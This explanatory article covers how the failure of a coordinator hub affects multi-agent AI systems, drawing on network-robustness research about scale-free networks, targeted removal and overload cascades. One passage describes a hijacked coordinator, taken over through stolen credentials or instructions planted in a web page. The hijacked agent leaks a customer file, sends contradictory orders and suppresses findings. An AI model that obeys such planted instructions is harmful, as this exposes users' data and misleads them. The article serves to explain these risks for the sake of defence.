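# How the failure of a central hub agent affects multi-agent AI systems

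## Agents, hubs and three ways a hub can fail

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs that work on tasks by sending one another messages. Each program, called an agent, receives messages, decides what to do and acts, for instance by searching the web, running code or writing to another agent. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Often one agent, called a hub, has far more connections than the others, and most messages pass through it. A hub's failure can do much more damage than an ordinary agent's.

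### A coordinator and five workers

For example, a user might ask a multi-agent research assistant what has driven the price of home batteries in Europe since 2020. One agent, the coordinator, reads the question and writes a plan with five parts: retail prices, the cost of lithium, imports, subsidies and installation costs. It sends each part to a different worker, an agent that carries out a subtask and reports back. The five workers search at the same time. They have no links to one another, and each sees only its own part of the question. When the reports arrive, the coordinator compares them, sends a worker back if something is missing, and writes the answer.

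Real products work in much the same way. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a lead agent that starts three to five subagents in parallel and compiles their findings. Each subagent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and returns only a condensed result. On Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. The coordinator is also called an orchestrator, supervisor or manager.

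The messages are mostly text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems whose agents exchange anything from free prose to code and formal design documents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even when a system prescribes a format, software usually checks the output only after the model has written it, and prompts the model again if the output doesn't fit. Such a check can catch a missing field, but not a coordinator's request for the wrong country's prices.

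### Star, chain, mesh and hierarchy

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. It can be drawn as a graph, with a dot, or node, for each agent and a line for each link. An arrow replaces the line where messages can travel in only one direction.

The research assistant is a star, with the coordinator in the middle and one link to each of its five workers. In a chain, the same six agents each pass their output to the next, which takes five links. In a mesh, every agent can write to every other agent. Each of n agents has n − 1 partners, and adding these up counts every link twice, so the mesh has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 15 for six agents. A hierarchy stacks coordinators in levels. If the research assistant had two team leaders between the coordinator and the workers, one with two workers and the other with three, it would have eight agents and seven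 links.

The difference in links between a star and a mesh grows quickly as agents are added. Fifty workers and a coordinator need 50 links as a star and 1,275 as a mesh. This is the usual first argument for a hub, but it is easy to overstate because fewer links need not mean fewer messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 configurations of single agents and teams on six sets of tasks. Relative to a single agent, they measured a communication overhead of 285% for teams with a coordinator and 263% for teams in which all agents talked to all others. In their accounting, traffic in both designs grows with the number of agents times the number of rounds, so repeated exchanges between a coordinator and its workers soon cancel any reduction in messages. A star still has fewer connections to set up and monitor.

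A better argument for a hub is that it can see the whole task, which no worker can, because it breaks up the request, assigns the parts, follows progress and decides when to stop. A hub also gives the builder one place to check results before they reach the user, and Kim and colleagues found that teams with central checking tended to pass on fewer errors. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) adds that the design resembles an ordinary organisation and lets developers test each specialist separately. *InconLens* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing agent systems, lists the design among the most widely used in practice, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends it as the starting point for most uses.

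Several of these sources warn that the coordinator is a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone stops the whole system. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* calls it a critical one, and Qi and colleagues list the risk alongside the advantages of global planning and simple routing.

Concern about hub failure predates language models. In the 1990s, designers of software agents for the Internet built "middle agents" to help agents find others that had the information they wanted. A matchmaker, like a telephone directory, gives an agent the address of a provider and leaves the two to communicate directly. A broker takes the request, picks a provider and passes back the result. *Matchmaking and Brokering* (Sycara, Decker and Williamson, 1996) tested models of both on a system that managed investment portfolios. Brokered systems were more vulnerable to certain failures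 but adapted faster when agents joined or left. *Middle-Agents for the Internet* (1997), by the same three researchers, compared the two again, with robustness and privacy among the criteria, and *A taxonomy of middle-agents for the Internet* (Wong and Sycara, 2000) set out the dimensions along which middle agents differ. *The Adaptive Agent Architecture*, by Kumar, Cohen and Levesque, called brokered systems brittle. Their experience with Quickset, a system that depended on a central "facilitator", led them to propose teams of brokers that could replace one another.

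### Which agents hold a network together

Three measures from the study of networks make the idea of a critical agent precise. The simplest is degree, the number of other nodes a node is directly linked to. In the research assistant, the coordinator has degree 5 and each worker has degree 1. When links run one way, in-degree is the number of links into a node and out-degree is the number of links out of it.

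Betweenness measures how much of the traffic between other nodes has to pass through a given node. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) gives the standard definition. For each pair of other nodes, it calculates the fraction of the shortest paths between them that run through the given node, then adds up these fractions. Freeman had already proved that the largest possible total in a network of n nodes is (n² − 3n + 2)/2, and that only the centre of a star reaches it. The research assistant has six nodes, so its coordinator scores 10, one for each pair of workers, because any two workers can reach each other only through the coordinator. The workers each score zero.

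The third measure is whether a node is an articulation point, which *Articulation Points in Complex Networks* (Tian, Bashan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a node whose removal disconnects the network. Removing the coordinator leaves five isolated workers, whereas the remaining five agents can still reach one another if a worker is removed. Three of the four topologies (a star, a chain and a hierarchy of the kind described above) are trees, networks with exactly one path between any two nodes. *Statistical analysis of articulation points in configuration model networks* (2018) notes that in a tree every node with two or more links is an articulation point. Workers at the ends of the branches have only one link, so they are not articulation points.

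| Topology | Agents | Links | Highest degree | Highest betweenness | Articulation points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Chain | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Mesh | 6 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchy | 8 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 3 |

Every agent in the mesh has the same degree as the star's coordinator, but losing one would not disconnect the others, because they are all directly linked. This is why a hub is defined as an agent with far more connections than *most others in its network*, not simply one with many. The chain has no hub, but losing any one of four of its agents would cut it in two. In the hierarchy, the leader of the three-worker team has the highest betweenness, above the top coordinator's 12.

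*MESA* (2026), a method for finding the riskiest channels in networks of language-model agents, applies similar measures to links instead of nodes. It rates a link as riskier when many shortest paths use it, and most of all when no other route exists, as with every spoke of a star. It lowers the risk score when the agents at either end have many connections, on the assumption that well-connected agents have more chances to compare what they receive.

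All these measures describe how agents are connected, not which agent decides. The top of the hierarchy has only two links, but it holds the plan and talks to the user. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* therefore specifies authority separately from topology. For each kind of decision, the design names either one agent or a rule, such as a vote, for combining several opinions. Authority and topology differ in the "independent" teams that Kim and colleagues tested, where all workers send their results to one central point, as in a star, but that point only joins the texts together and never plans or compares. *BusMA* (2026) similarly distinguishes hubs that manage from hubs that only route messages. Agents lose their connections when either kind of hub fails, but they also lose the plan if the hub was a coordinator.

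### Silence, error and takeover

Freeman, summarising work on human groups from the 1940s and 1950s, wrote that a person on the paths between others can influence the group by "withholding or distorting information in transmission". A hub agent can fail in three similar ways. It can stop and so withhold information, it can make errors that distort information, or an adversary can take control of it and distort information deliberately.

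Suppose first that the coordinator of the research assistant crashes ten minutes into the job, or that the company serving its language model has an outage. Engineers call this a crash fault. The worker studying lithium finishes its report and sends it to a program that is no longer running. The worker studying subsidies has asked whether to include Norway, and it keeps waiting because it can't tell a crashed coordinator from a slow one. Much of the research may be complete, but the user gets nothing because no remaining agent has the plan for putting it together.

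Losing a worker usually does less harm than losing the hub. In *PANDA* (2026), a design for fault-tolerant agent systems, the coordinator detects a crashed worker and replaces it. The coordinator itself can be replaced without starting over only if another agent has a saved copy of its progress and notices that it is gone. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, however, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish before continuing, so one slow subagent could hold up the whole system. A worker can therefore stall a star even if it is not an articulation point, when the coordinator waits for it without a time limit.

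A coordinator that makes a mistake keeps running and sending instructions. Suppose it misreads the question and asks all five workers about the United States. Each worker receives a clear, ordinary request and carries it out well. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that workers in this design generally cannot see the full task, so nothing in any single message looks wrong to them. Vague instructions can do similar damage. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others did the same work on 2025 supply chains.

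Errors also arise when workers report back to the coordinator. If the worker on imports finds a new tariff that changes what the worker on retail prices should look for, the coordinator has to recognise the connection and pass it on. Anthropic warns that summaries often lose important details after several such handoffs. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) emphasises this kind of failure. It traced breakdowns in four types of system, including research and coding teams, and found that the main weakness was the coordinator's loss of overall logical oversight, more than any lack of tools.

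In the last case, an attacker controls what the coordinator sends. The attacker might steal its credentials or plant instructions in a web page that it reads. As before, the workers see ordinary requests from the usual sender and have little reason to doubt them. But now the coordinator may ask the worker on retail prices to include a customer file in its report, tell two workers contradictory things, or drop a finding that would embarrass a particular manufacturer.

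Computer scientists call it a Byzantine fault when part of a system keeps sending messages that may be false or inconsistent, whatever the cause. That term is enough for some purposes, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones. A worker could hardly tell the two apart from a single false message, but the distinction matters when builders choose defences. Accidental errors are not targeted, and a second attempt may not repeat them. An attacker can choose the most harmful message, the worker most likely to obey it and, with some knowledge of the system's checks, wording that passes them.

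### Designed teams and open networks

The research assistant is a small team of agents with one owner. Its builder appointed the coordinator, so the builder knows which agent it is and can decide in advance what should happen if it fails. Reid and colleagues call such settings "governed" and distinguish them from those where different organisations deploy the agents, perhaps without shared rules or with conflicting aims.

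Hubs can form in those open settings without anyone appointing them. Suppose the worker on retail prices gets its figures from an outside agent that sells market data, and thousands of other companies' agents use the same one because it is cheap and reliable. Their separate choices have made the data agent a hub, though it gives no orders and has no information about their plans. Perhaps none of its customers knows how many others depend on it. New protocols make such links easier to form. Qi and colleagues describe two, Google's Agent2Agent and the Agent Network Protocol, that let agents from different makers find one another and exchange messages.

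The same three failures are possible there, but their effects can differ. If the data agent goes silent, the worker may find another supplier, and agents that never used it may be unaffected. If it publishes a wrong price, the error reaches thousands of separate teams, each with its own coordinator. Losing the centre of a star cuts off every worker at once, but a large network usually has other routes, so the useful measure of damage is how many of the remaining agents can still reach one another. That number depends heavily on how unevenly the links are spread, most of all in scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many links.

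## What removing nodes does to a scale-free network

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links is roughly proportional to k^(−γ). The exponent γ lies between 2 and 3 in many examples physicists have measured. If γ is 2.5, nodes with 20 links are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 10, and the same is true of nodes with 200 links compared with nodes with 100. Because doubling the number of links always reduces the share of nodes by the same factor, the network has no typical number of links per node, or scale.

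Scale-free networks are usually compared with random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link and most nodes have close to the average number of links. In a random graph with an average of four links per node, fewer than one node in a trillion trillion would have 40 links. In a scale-free network with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum of one link per node, about one node in 500 has 40 or more.

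Researchers dispute how many real networks follow a power law closely, but a simple process can produce a network that does. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, by Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, describes a model by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert in which a network starts with a few nodes and gains one at a time. Each new node comes with a fixed number of links. The chance that a link goes to a particular existing node is that node's degree divided by the sum of all degrees, a rule called preferential attachment. An agent with 30 links, in a network whose degrees add up to 300, has a 10% chance of getting the next link, and each link it gains improves its chances of getting more. The market-data agent could have become a hub in this way if new customers tended to pick the supplier that most others already used.

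As the network grows, the exponent of its degree distribution approaches 3, regardless of how many links each new node adds. The model needs both growth and preferential attachment to produce a scale-free network. Growth alone gives a distribution that falls off too quickly for large hubs. If nodes attach preferentially but the network doesn't grow, their degrees cluster around the average.

### Random and targeted removal

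In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási tested what happens when a scale-free network loses nodes. They built a random graph and a network grown by preferential attachment, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. They then deleted nodes along with their links. Random removal deletes nodes by chance, as accidents do. Targeted removal deletes the best-connected node first, then the next, as an attacker who knew the network's structure might.

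Two smaller networks, one random and one scale-free, each had 130 nodes and 215 links. The five best-connected nodes had direct links to only 27% of the nodes in the random graph, compared with more than 60% in the scale-free network.

The first measure of damage was the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In the random graph, this length rose steadily as nodes were removed, and for the small losses tested, the choice of nodes made no real difference. In the scale-free network, losing a random 5% of the nodes left the average unchanged, but losing the best-connected 5% doubled it. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so a node removed at random is nearly always one that few shortest paths run through.

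The second measure was the size of the giant component, the largest set of nodes that can still reach one another. Under random removal, the scale-free network's giant component shrank slowly as nodes dropped off one by one, with no sudden collapse. Under targeted removal, the network broke into many small pieces once about 18% of the nodes were gone. The paper gives a threshold of about 28% for the random graph.

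Albert and colleagues repeated the tests on two real networks. The first was a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links, where each node was a domain of up to hundreds of routers and computers. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes, several times the failure rate of real routers, did not change the average path length. Removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the network broke up when about 3% were removed this way. The second was a sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages and about 1.5 million links. It stayed in one large piece when many pages were removed at random, but broke up abruptly once it lost the 6.7% of pages with the most outgoing links.

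### When a giant component exists

A short calculation explains these simulated and measured results. It uses only two averages, the mean degree ⟨k⟩ and the mean of the squared degrees ⟨k²⟩.

Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at one end. A node with ten links is at the end of ten links, so this procedure arrives there ten times as often as at a node with one. The chance of arriving at a node of degree k is therefore kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where P(k) is the share of nodes with that degree. Multiplying by k and adding up over all degrees gives the average degree of the nodes reached:

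κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

One of those links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1 to follow. If κ − 1 is above one, each step reaches more new nodes than the last, and the connected set grows to include a sizeable share of the network. If it is below one, the search soon runs out of new nodes. A giant component therefore exists when κ is greater than 2.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this condition independently in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), five years after the mathematicians Molloy and Reed had derived it by a different method. The condition assumes that links join nodes at random, given their degrees, and that short loops are rare.

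Now remove a random fraction f of the nodes. Each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − f, so the average number of usable onward links drops to (1 − f)(κ − 1). The giant component disappears when this reaches one, at a critical fraction of

f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

Here κ is the value before any removal. Cohen and colleagues got the same result by calculating how removal changes the degrees. After removal, κ becomes κ(1 − f) + f, and setting this equal to 2 gives the formula above.

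In a random graph ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² + ⟨k⟩, so κ is ⟨k⟩ + 1 and f_c is 1 − 1/⟨k⟩. The threshold is about 0.67 for a mean degree of 3 and 0.75 for a mean degree of 4, the value in the experiment of 2000. The paper's figure of 28% therefore can't be the threshold for random removal. It fits targeted removal much better, and *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, a later review by two of the same researchers, Albert and Barabási, plots separate curves for the two kinds of removal in the random graph. So even a random graph breaks up sooner when its best-connected nodes are removed first, though the gap is much wider in a scale-free network.

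### Why random removal does so little damage

In a scale-free network, κ depends mostly on the largest hubs. If the exponent is 2.5, nodes of degree k contribute an amount proportional to k × k^(−2.5), or k^(−1.5), to the mean degree. These amounts shrink so quickly as k increases that their total approaches a fixed value, however large the biggest hub is. The same nodes contribute an amount proportional to k^(−0.5) to ⟨k²⟩, which shrinks so slowly that the total keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the largest degree. For any exponent between 2 and 3, the mean degree likewise stays finite while ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit.

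Larger networks have larger hubs, because rare degrees have more chances to occur. Cohen and colleagues estimated the largest degree, K, as the one that only a single node in the network should reach or exceed. With a minimum degree of 1, this gives K ≈ N^(1/(γ − 1)) for N nodes. Treating degree as a continuous quantity, as they did, a network with 10,000 nodes, an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1 has these values:

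- largest degree: K ≈ 10,000^(2/3) ≈ 464
- κ ≈ √464 ≈ 21.5
- threshold: f_c ≈ 1 − 1/20.5 ≈ 0.95

Summing over whole-number degrees, as in a real network, changes the result only slightly, giving a κ of about 16.5 and an f_c of about 0.94. This means about 94% of nodes would have to fail at random before the giant component disappeared.

With this exponent and minimum degree, κ is about equal to the cube root of N, so the threshold approaches 1 as the network grows. It is roughly 0.73 for 100 nodes and 0.99 for a million. Above an exponent of 3, ⟨k²⟩ and the advantage both stay finite. At 3.5, the threshold is near 0.5 for any large network, according to both the formula and simulations by Cohen and colleagues.

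A network with a threshold of 0.95 may stop working normally well before it has lost 95% of its nodes. *Network robustness and fragility*, by Callaway, Newman and colleagues, gives exact formulas for the size of the giant component. The formulas imply that in a very large network with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, the giant component initially contains about 61% of the nodes. After a random loss of half the nodes, it still exists but contains only about 27% of those left, so most of the surviving agents are outside it.

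The formula also fails for a small star, whose links are not random. For a coordinator with 50 workers, it gives a threshold of about 0.96, yet a single failure breaks the star if it hits the coordinator. *Network Science*, a textbook by Barabási, gives the chance that one random failure hits the hub as 1/N. That chance is small in a star with thousands of nodes, but it is one in six in the research assistant if all its agents are equally likely to fail.

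### Why targeted removal reverses the result

Targeted removal affects κ in two ways. It takes out the hubs that made ⟨k²⟩ so large, which lowers the largest degree. It also deletes the links between those hubs and the remaining nodes, and the hubs have far more than their share of links. Cohen, Erez and colleagues combined both effects in one equation in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001).

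The equation is easy to solve for an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1. Let K′ be the largest degree that remains. Removing the top fraction f of nodes leaves K′ = f^(−2/3) and deletes a share f^(1/3) of all link ends, which equals 1/√K′. Among the surviving nodes, κ would be √K′ if none of their links had gone. But each onward link now leads to a deleted hub with probability 1/√K′, so the giant component disappears when

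(1 − 1/√K′)(√K′ − 1) = 1

The solution is √K′ ≈ 2.62, which gives K′ ≈ 6.9 and f ≈ 0.056. Removing the best-connected 5.6% of nodes breaks the network, deleting 38% of all link ends and reducing the largest degree from 464 to about 7. By the same continuous approximation, 95% of nodes would have to be removed at random to break it.

The approximation matters more here than it did for random removal. With whole-number degrees, the threshold falls to about 2% of nodes, which have about a quarter of all link ends. This is close to the exact result of Callaway and colleagues, who found that removing the top 1% was enough at an exponent of 2.7.

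The table compares calculated thresholds with measured ones. The first two rows follow from the condition on κ with whole-number degrees, and the others are from *Network Science*.

| Network | Share removed at random before break-up | Share removed by targeting before break-up |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, mean degree 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Scale-free, exponent 2.5, 10,000 nodes | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Internet routers | 0.92 | 0.16 |
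| World Wide Web | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Email | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Power grid | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Scientific citations | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Real networks differ a good deal in how much damage they can withstand. The citation network has so many links that it survives the loss of most of its hubs, whereas the email network breaks up after losing 4% of its nodes. The power grid, which isn't scale-free, has no special resistance to random failure. For the Internet and the web, the targeted thresholds are well above the 3% and 6.7% that Albert and colleagues reported. The textbook uses a map of 192,244 routers instead of 6,209 domains, and its criterion for a broken network is a giant component below 1% of its original size. On that router map κ is 37.9, so the formula predicts a random-removal threshold of 0.97, somewhat above the measured 0.92. The direction of the effect is well established, but no single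 percentage applies to all networks with hubs.

Researchers also disagreed about whether to call such networks fragile. Another group had noticed that the web stayed in one large piece even without any of its well-connected pages. Callaway and colleagues showed that both sides were right. At an exponent of 2.7, an attacker needs to remove only 1% of the nodes to break the network apart, but that 1% includes every node with more than about ten links. The network is therefore fragile when judged by how many nodes must be removed, but looks sturdier when judged by how few links a node can have and still need to be removed.

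The calculations also show that losing one hub rarely breaks up a large network. The biggest hub in the 10,000-node example has 464 links, less than 2% of all link ends, and the network stays connected without it because many other hubs remain. To break up the network, an attacker would need to remove about 200 nodes and know which ones to choose. The research assistant has only one hub, so removing that agent is enough to break up the system.

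Some nodes become critical only after others are removed, so an attacker who updates its targets as the network changes can do even more damage. In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues found that attacks often did more harm when they recalculated degree or betweenness after every removal instead of using the original ranking.

### Measuring damage before the break-up

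Communication gets worse well before a network breaks apart. Cohen and colleagues argued that, close to the threshold, the average distance between nodes in the giant component grows with the square root of its size. In a well-connected network, it grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the size. Two agents near the threshold may therefore still be connected, but only by a very long route.

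Average path length is a poor guide to this kind of damage, because the distance between two nodes with no route between them is infinite. Researchers often avoid this problem by measuring paths only inside the giant component, but that can make a ruined network look healthy. In a scale-free network with 5,000 nodes and 10,000 links, Crucitti and colleagues found that the average path was 30 links long after they removed the top 10% of the nodes, but only 4 after they removed 20%. The average fell because the network had broken into fragments too small to contain long paths.

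They proposed a measure called efficiency instead. It is the average, over every pair of nodes, of 1 divided by the length of the shortest path between them, with a pair counting as zero if no path connects it. A mesh scores 1 because all its agents are one link apart. In the six-agent research assistant, five pairs are one link apart and the other ten are two links apart, so the score is (5 × 1 + 10 × ½)/15, or about 0.67. Losing the coordinator reduces the score to zero, while losing a worker hardly changes it.

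In the 5,000-node network, efficiency began at 0.24, compared with 0.15 for a random graph with the same number of links. Hubs provide shortcuts, so a scale-free network is better connected as long as they work. Removing the top 2% of nodes halved efficiency to 0.12, and removing 10% brought it close to zero. Removing a random 2% made little difference. The effect was weaker in a second kind of scale-free network, in which a node's neighbours were often linked to one another. Losing the top 2% reduced that network's efficiency from 0.12 to 0.08.

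### Overload cascades

These calculations assume that the surviving nodes carry on as before, but in practice they may have to take over the missing hub's work. Suppose the market-data agent answers 900 requests a minute, and two smaller rivals answer 100 each and can handle up to 120. If the large agent fails and its customers split evenly between the rivals, each rival faces 550 requests a minute and fails too. If eleven equal suppliers had shared the same 1,100 requests, the loss of one would have given each of the others only ten more, which they could have handled.

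*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) presents a general model of this process. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path, so a node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, much like its betweenness. Each node can carry 1 + α times its original load, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, traffic moves to the new shortest paths. Any node this overloads also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

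In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, removing the single most heavily loaded node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, this removal shrank the largest connected group of nodes by more than 20%. A failure that began at a random node usually did very little. Networks in which every node had exactly three links had no cascades, even with only 5% spare capacity. Removing one key node from a scale-free network with a similar number of links and the same spare capacity could reduce it to less than a tenth of its original size.

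The model therefore weakens the earlier conclusion that a large network can withstand the loss of a hub. On a map of the Internet with 6,474 nodes, removing one important node could disconnect more than 20% of the network, even with 40% spare capacity. In overload failures, a node's load matters more than its number of links. Motter and Lai also tested the power grid of the western United States, where nodes have fairly similar numbers of links but uneven loads. Removing the best-connected nodes didn't set off large cascades, but removing one heavily loaded node cut the giant component by more than half.

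When several nodes fail at once, the network's survival can depend on whether the initial loss exceeds a critical size. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) used the same model and found that most of the network survived losses below that size, while larger losses caused overloads that continued until nothing was left.

These results depend on the harsh assumptions that overloaded nodes fail completely and permanently and that all traffic takes the shortest route. A real data supplier could turn away new customers, make them wait or rent more computing power, and its customers could use yesterday's prices. The model shows how one failure can spread through working agents, but its figure of 3,000 lost nodes isn't a forecast for any particular system.

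### What the giant component leaves out

Deleting a node represents only a hub that stops communicating. If the market-data agent publishes a wrong price, or an attacker takes control of it, all its links remain in place, so the giant component, the average path length and the efficiency score do not change.

Good connections can even make such a failure worse. Callaway and colleagues note that the same equations describe the spread of a disease, with immune people in place of deleted nodes. Suppose every agent passes on a false price unless it checks the figure first. In the 10,000-node example, about 94% of agents, chosen at random, would have to check the price to stop the error from spreading widely. If the best-connected agents did the checking, about 2% would be enough. Albert and Barabási describe a related finding by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani that an infection can spread through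 an entire scale-free network however low its transmission rate.

A path between two agents doesn't guarantee that messages will travel along it. Internet routers routinely forward strangers' data, but a company's agent may have no reason to relay a competitor's request. Under random removal, each node fails independently, but a thousand agents that use the same language model can all stop during one outage, whether or not they are hubs.

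The giant component also doesn't show whether the agents finish their work. If the research assistant's five workers had direct links to one another, they would all remain in the giant component after the coordinator crashed, but the plan would still be lost. Conversely, if the market-data agent fails just after sending out the day's prices, thousands of teams lose their only connection to one another, but each can still finish its report.

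## Whether networks of AI agents have fragile hubs

The market-data agent with thousands of customers is an invented example, and researchers have measured few real networks of AI agents. But network scientists have argued for two decades about whether older networks, including the Internet, have fragile hubs. They disagree about how unevenly links are distributed in real networks, and about whether the best-connected nodes are in positions where losing them would do much damage.

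### How many real networks are scale-free

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 networks, including biological, technological and social ones. They fitted a power law to the best-connected nodes of each network, checked whether the data could plausibly have come from it, and compared it with other distributions. The log-normal distribution, which can also produce large hubs but isn't scale-free, fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases.

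Only 4% of the networks met the strictest definition of scale-free, which requires a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 that fits at least as well as the alternatives. About 29% met a much looser definition, which requires only that a power law be plausible, and 49% showed no evidence of scale-free structure. No social network met either of the two strictest definitions.

Barabási, who helped create the scale-free model, had replied to an early version of Broido and Clauset's paper in a 2018 commentary, *Love is All You Need*. He argues that nobody should expect real networks to follow a pure power law, because they also lose nodes and add links between old ones, which changes the degree distribution in predictable ways. He also points out that networks grown on a computer by preferential attachment never reached the top category. One reason is that a directed network has several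 degree distributions, and most of them had to pass the test. For example, the number of citations a paper receives may follow a power law, but the number of references it lists depends partly on journals' policies. In the published version, Broido and Clauset also tried counting a network if any one distribution passed. The computer-grown networks then reached the top category, but only 18% of the real ones did.

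Other critics changed the definition or questioned the test. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues counted a network as scale-free if its degree distribution approached a power law among the hubs, whatever its shape at low degrees. In their collection, 49% of undirected networks qualified, as did 82% of directed networks for either incoming or outgoing links, but only 24% of directed networks qualified for both. However, their definition admits exponents up to 5, while extreme resistance to random failure requires an exponent below 3. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compared networks with smaller samples of themselves and found that many behaved as scale-free networks of limited size should. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) objected that nobody knows how much data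 Broido and Clauset's classifier needs to be accurate.

An agent network can have fragile hubs without being scale-free, so the dispute matters less for hub failure than it might seem. Holme (2019) suggests in *Rare and everywhere* that whether a distribution has a heavy tail, with far more large hubs than a random graph would have, is more important than whether a power law fits it. Barabási likewise argues that a high ⟨k²⟩ is enough to make a network fragile to attack. Broido and Clauset accept that heavy tails are enough for some calculations, but they found little sign that ⟨k²⟩ grows with network size as quickly as the theory assumes. The formula for an ideal power law may therefore badly misjudge how many nodes an agent network can lose.

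### Hubs at the edge of the Internet

Even a complete list of how many links each agent has isn't enough to determine how much damage the loss of a hub would do. For example, a network of eleven agents could have one hub with five links, five agents with two and five with one. In one arrangement, the hub joins five chains of two agents each, and losing it leaves five separate pairs. In another, four agents are linked only to the hub, and its fifth link leads to a chain of six. Losing the hub then isolates four agents, but the other six stay connected.

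Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, argued that the usual threshold calculation assumes random links, but engineers don't connect the Internet's routers at random. A router can process only so much traffic, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so providers gather traffic from many users at the edge and send it over a small number of fast lines. Abilene, an American academic network that published its full specifications, had a backbone linking routers in 11 cities. Any routers with many connections were in the local networks at its edge.

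To measure the difference, Doyle and colleagues compared two small model networks with identical degrees and the same limits on router capacity. One followed Abilene's design, and the other had its hubs in the centre, linked to one another. The Abilene-like network could carry about 118 times as much traffic, because the central hubs in the other quickly became bottlenecks. They then removed the routers whose loss did the most damage, one after another, and rerouted the traffic. The network with central hubs was fragile, as scale-free theory predicts, but the Abilene-like network was robust and performed better even after substantial damage than the other did intact.

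They also scored each network on how strongly its hubs link to other hubs. The score is calculated by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of each link, adding up the products, and dividing by the largest total possible with those degrees. The network with central hubs scored 1, a network typical of preferential attachment scored 0.61, and the designed network scored 0.34. Random growth almost never produces a score as low as 0.34, so models based on it miss designs of this kind. *DIMES*, a project to map the real Internet, found that the routers with the most links lay outside the core, which supports the argument.

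This argument does not fully answer the removal experiment of 2000, whose Internet map showed domains instead of individual routers. Replying on a mailing list for network operators, sgorman1 (2005) accepted that the scale-free model did not describe the Internet, but had seen no refutation of the tests on measured data. In *New Model of Internet Topology Using k-shell Decomposition*, Carmi, Havlin and colleagues studied about 20,000 autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the Internet. They found a nucleus of about 100 highly connected systems, and some outlying systems that reached the rest only through the nucleus. A large middle group could still carry traffic without routing it through the nucleus.

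*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* questions what it means to remove a node from a map of the Internet whose links stand for business relationships. An attacker cannot switch off a company such as Sprintlink as if it were a single machine, and a realistic test would have to include how Internet traffic reroutes. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019) report in *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”* that most network engineers now consider the question of fragile router hubs closed, while many network scientists still repeat the original claim.

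AI agents face fewer physical limits than routers do. Doyle and colleagues note that web pages can link to one another almost without constraint, and an agent can likewise add a contact without a new cable. Central hubs are therefore more plausible among agents than among routers. But agents still have to process their messages, and a popular agent may need many running copies to keep up. Losing one copy would then not remove the hub.

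Doyle and colleagues also argue that the Internet copes well when parts disappear but badly when parts keep running and misuse its rules, as worms and hijacked machines do. If the same is true of agent networks, a hub that sends false messages would be more dangerous than one that stops sending them.

### The hubs of Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. For *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected data on 39,924 users, 235,572 posts and about 1.54 million comments. They drew an arrow from each commenter to the agent whose post it commented on. An agent's in-degree is the number of different agents that commented on its posts, and its out-degree is the number of different agents whose posts it commented on.

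Attention was very uneven, with a median in-degree of 6, a mean of 14.4 and a maximum of 1,031. Activity was even more uneven. The median user wrote one comment, while one account wrote 120,969, about 8% of the total.

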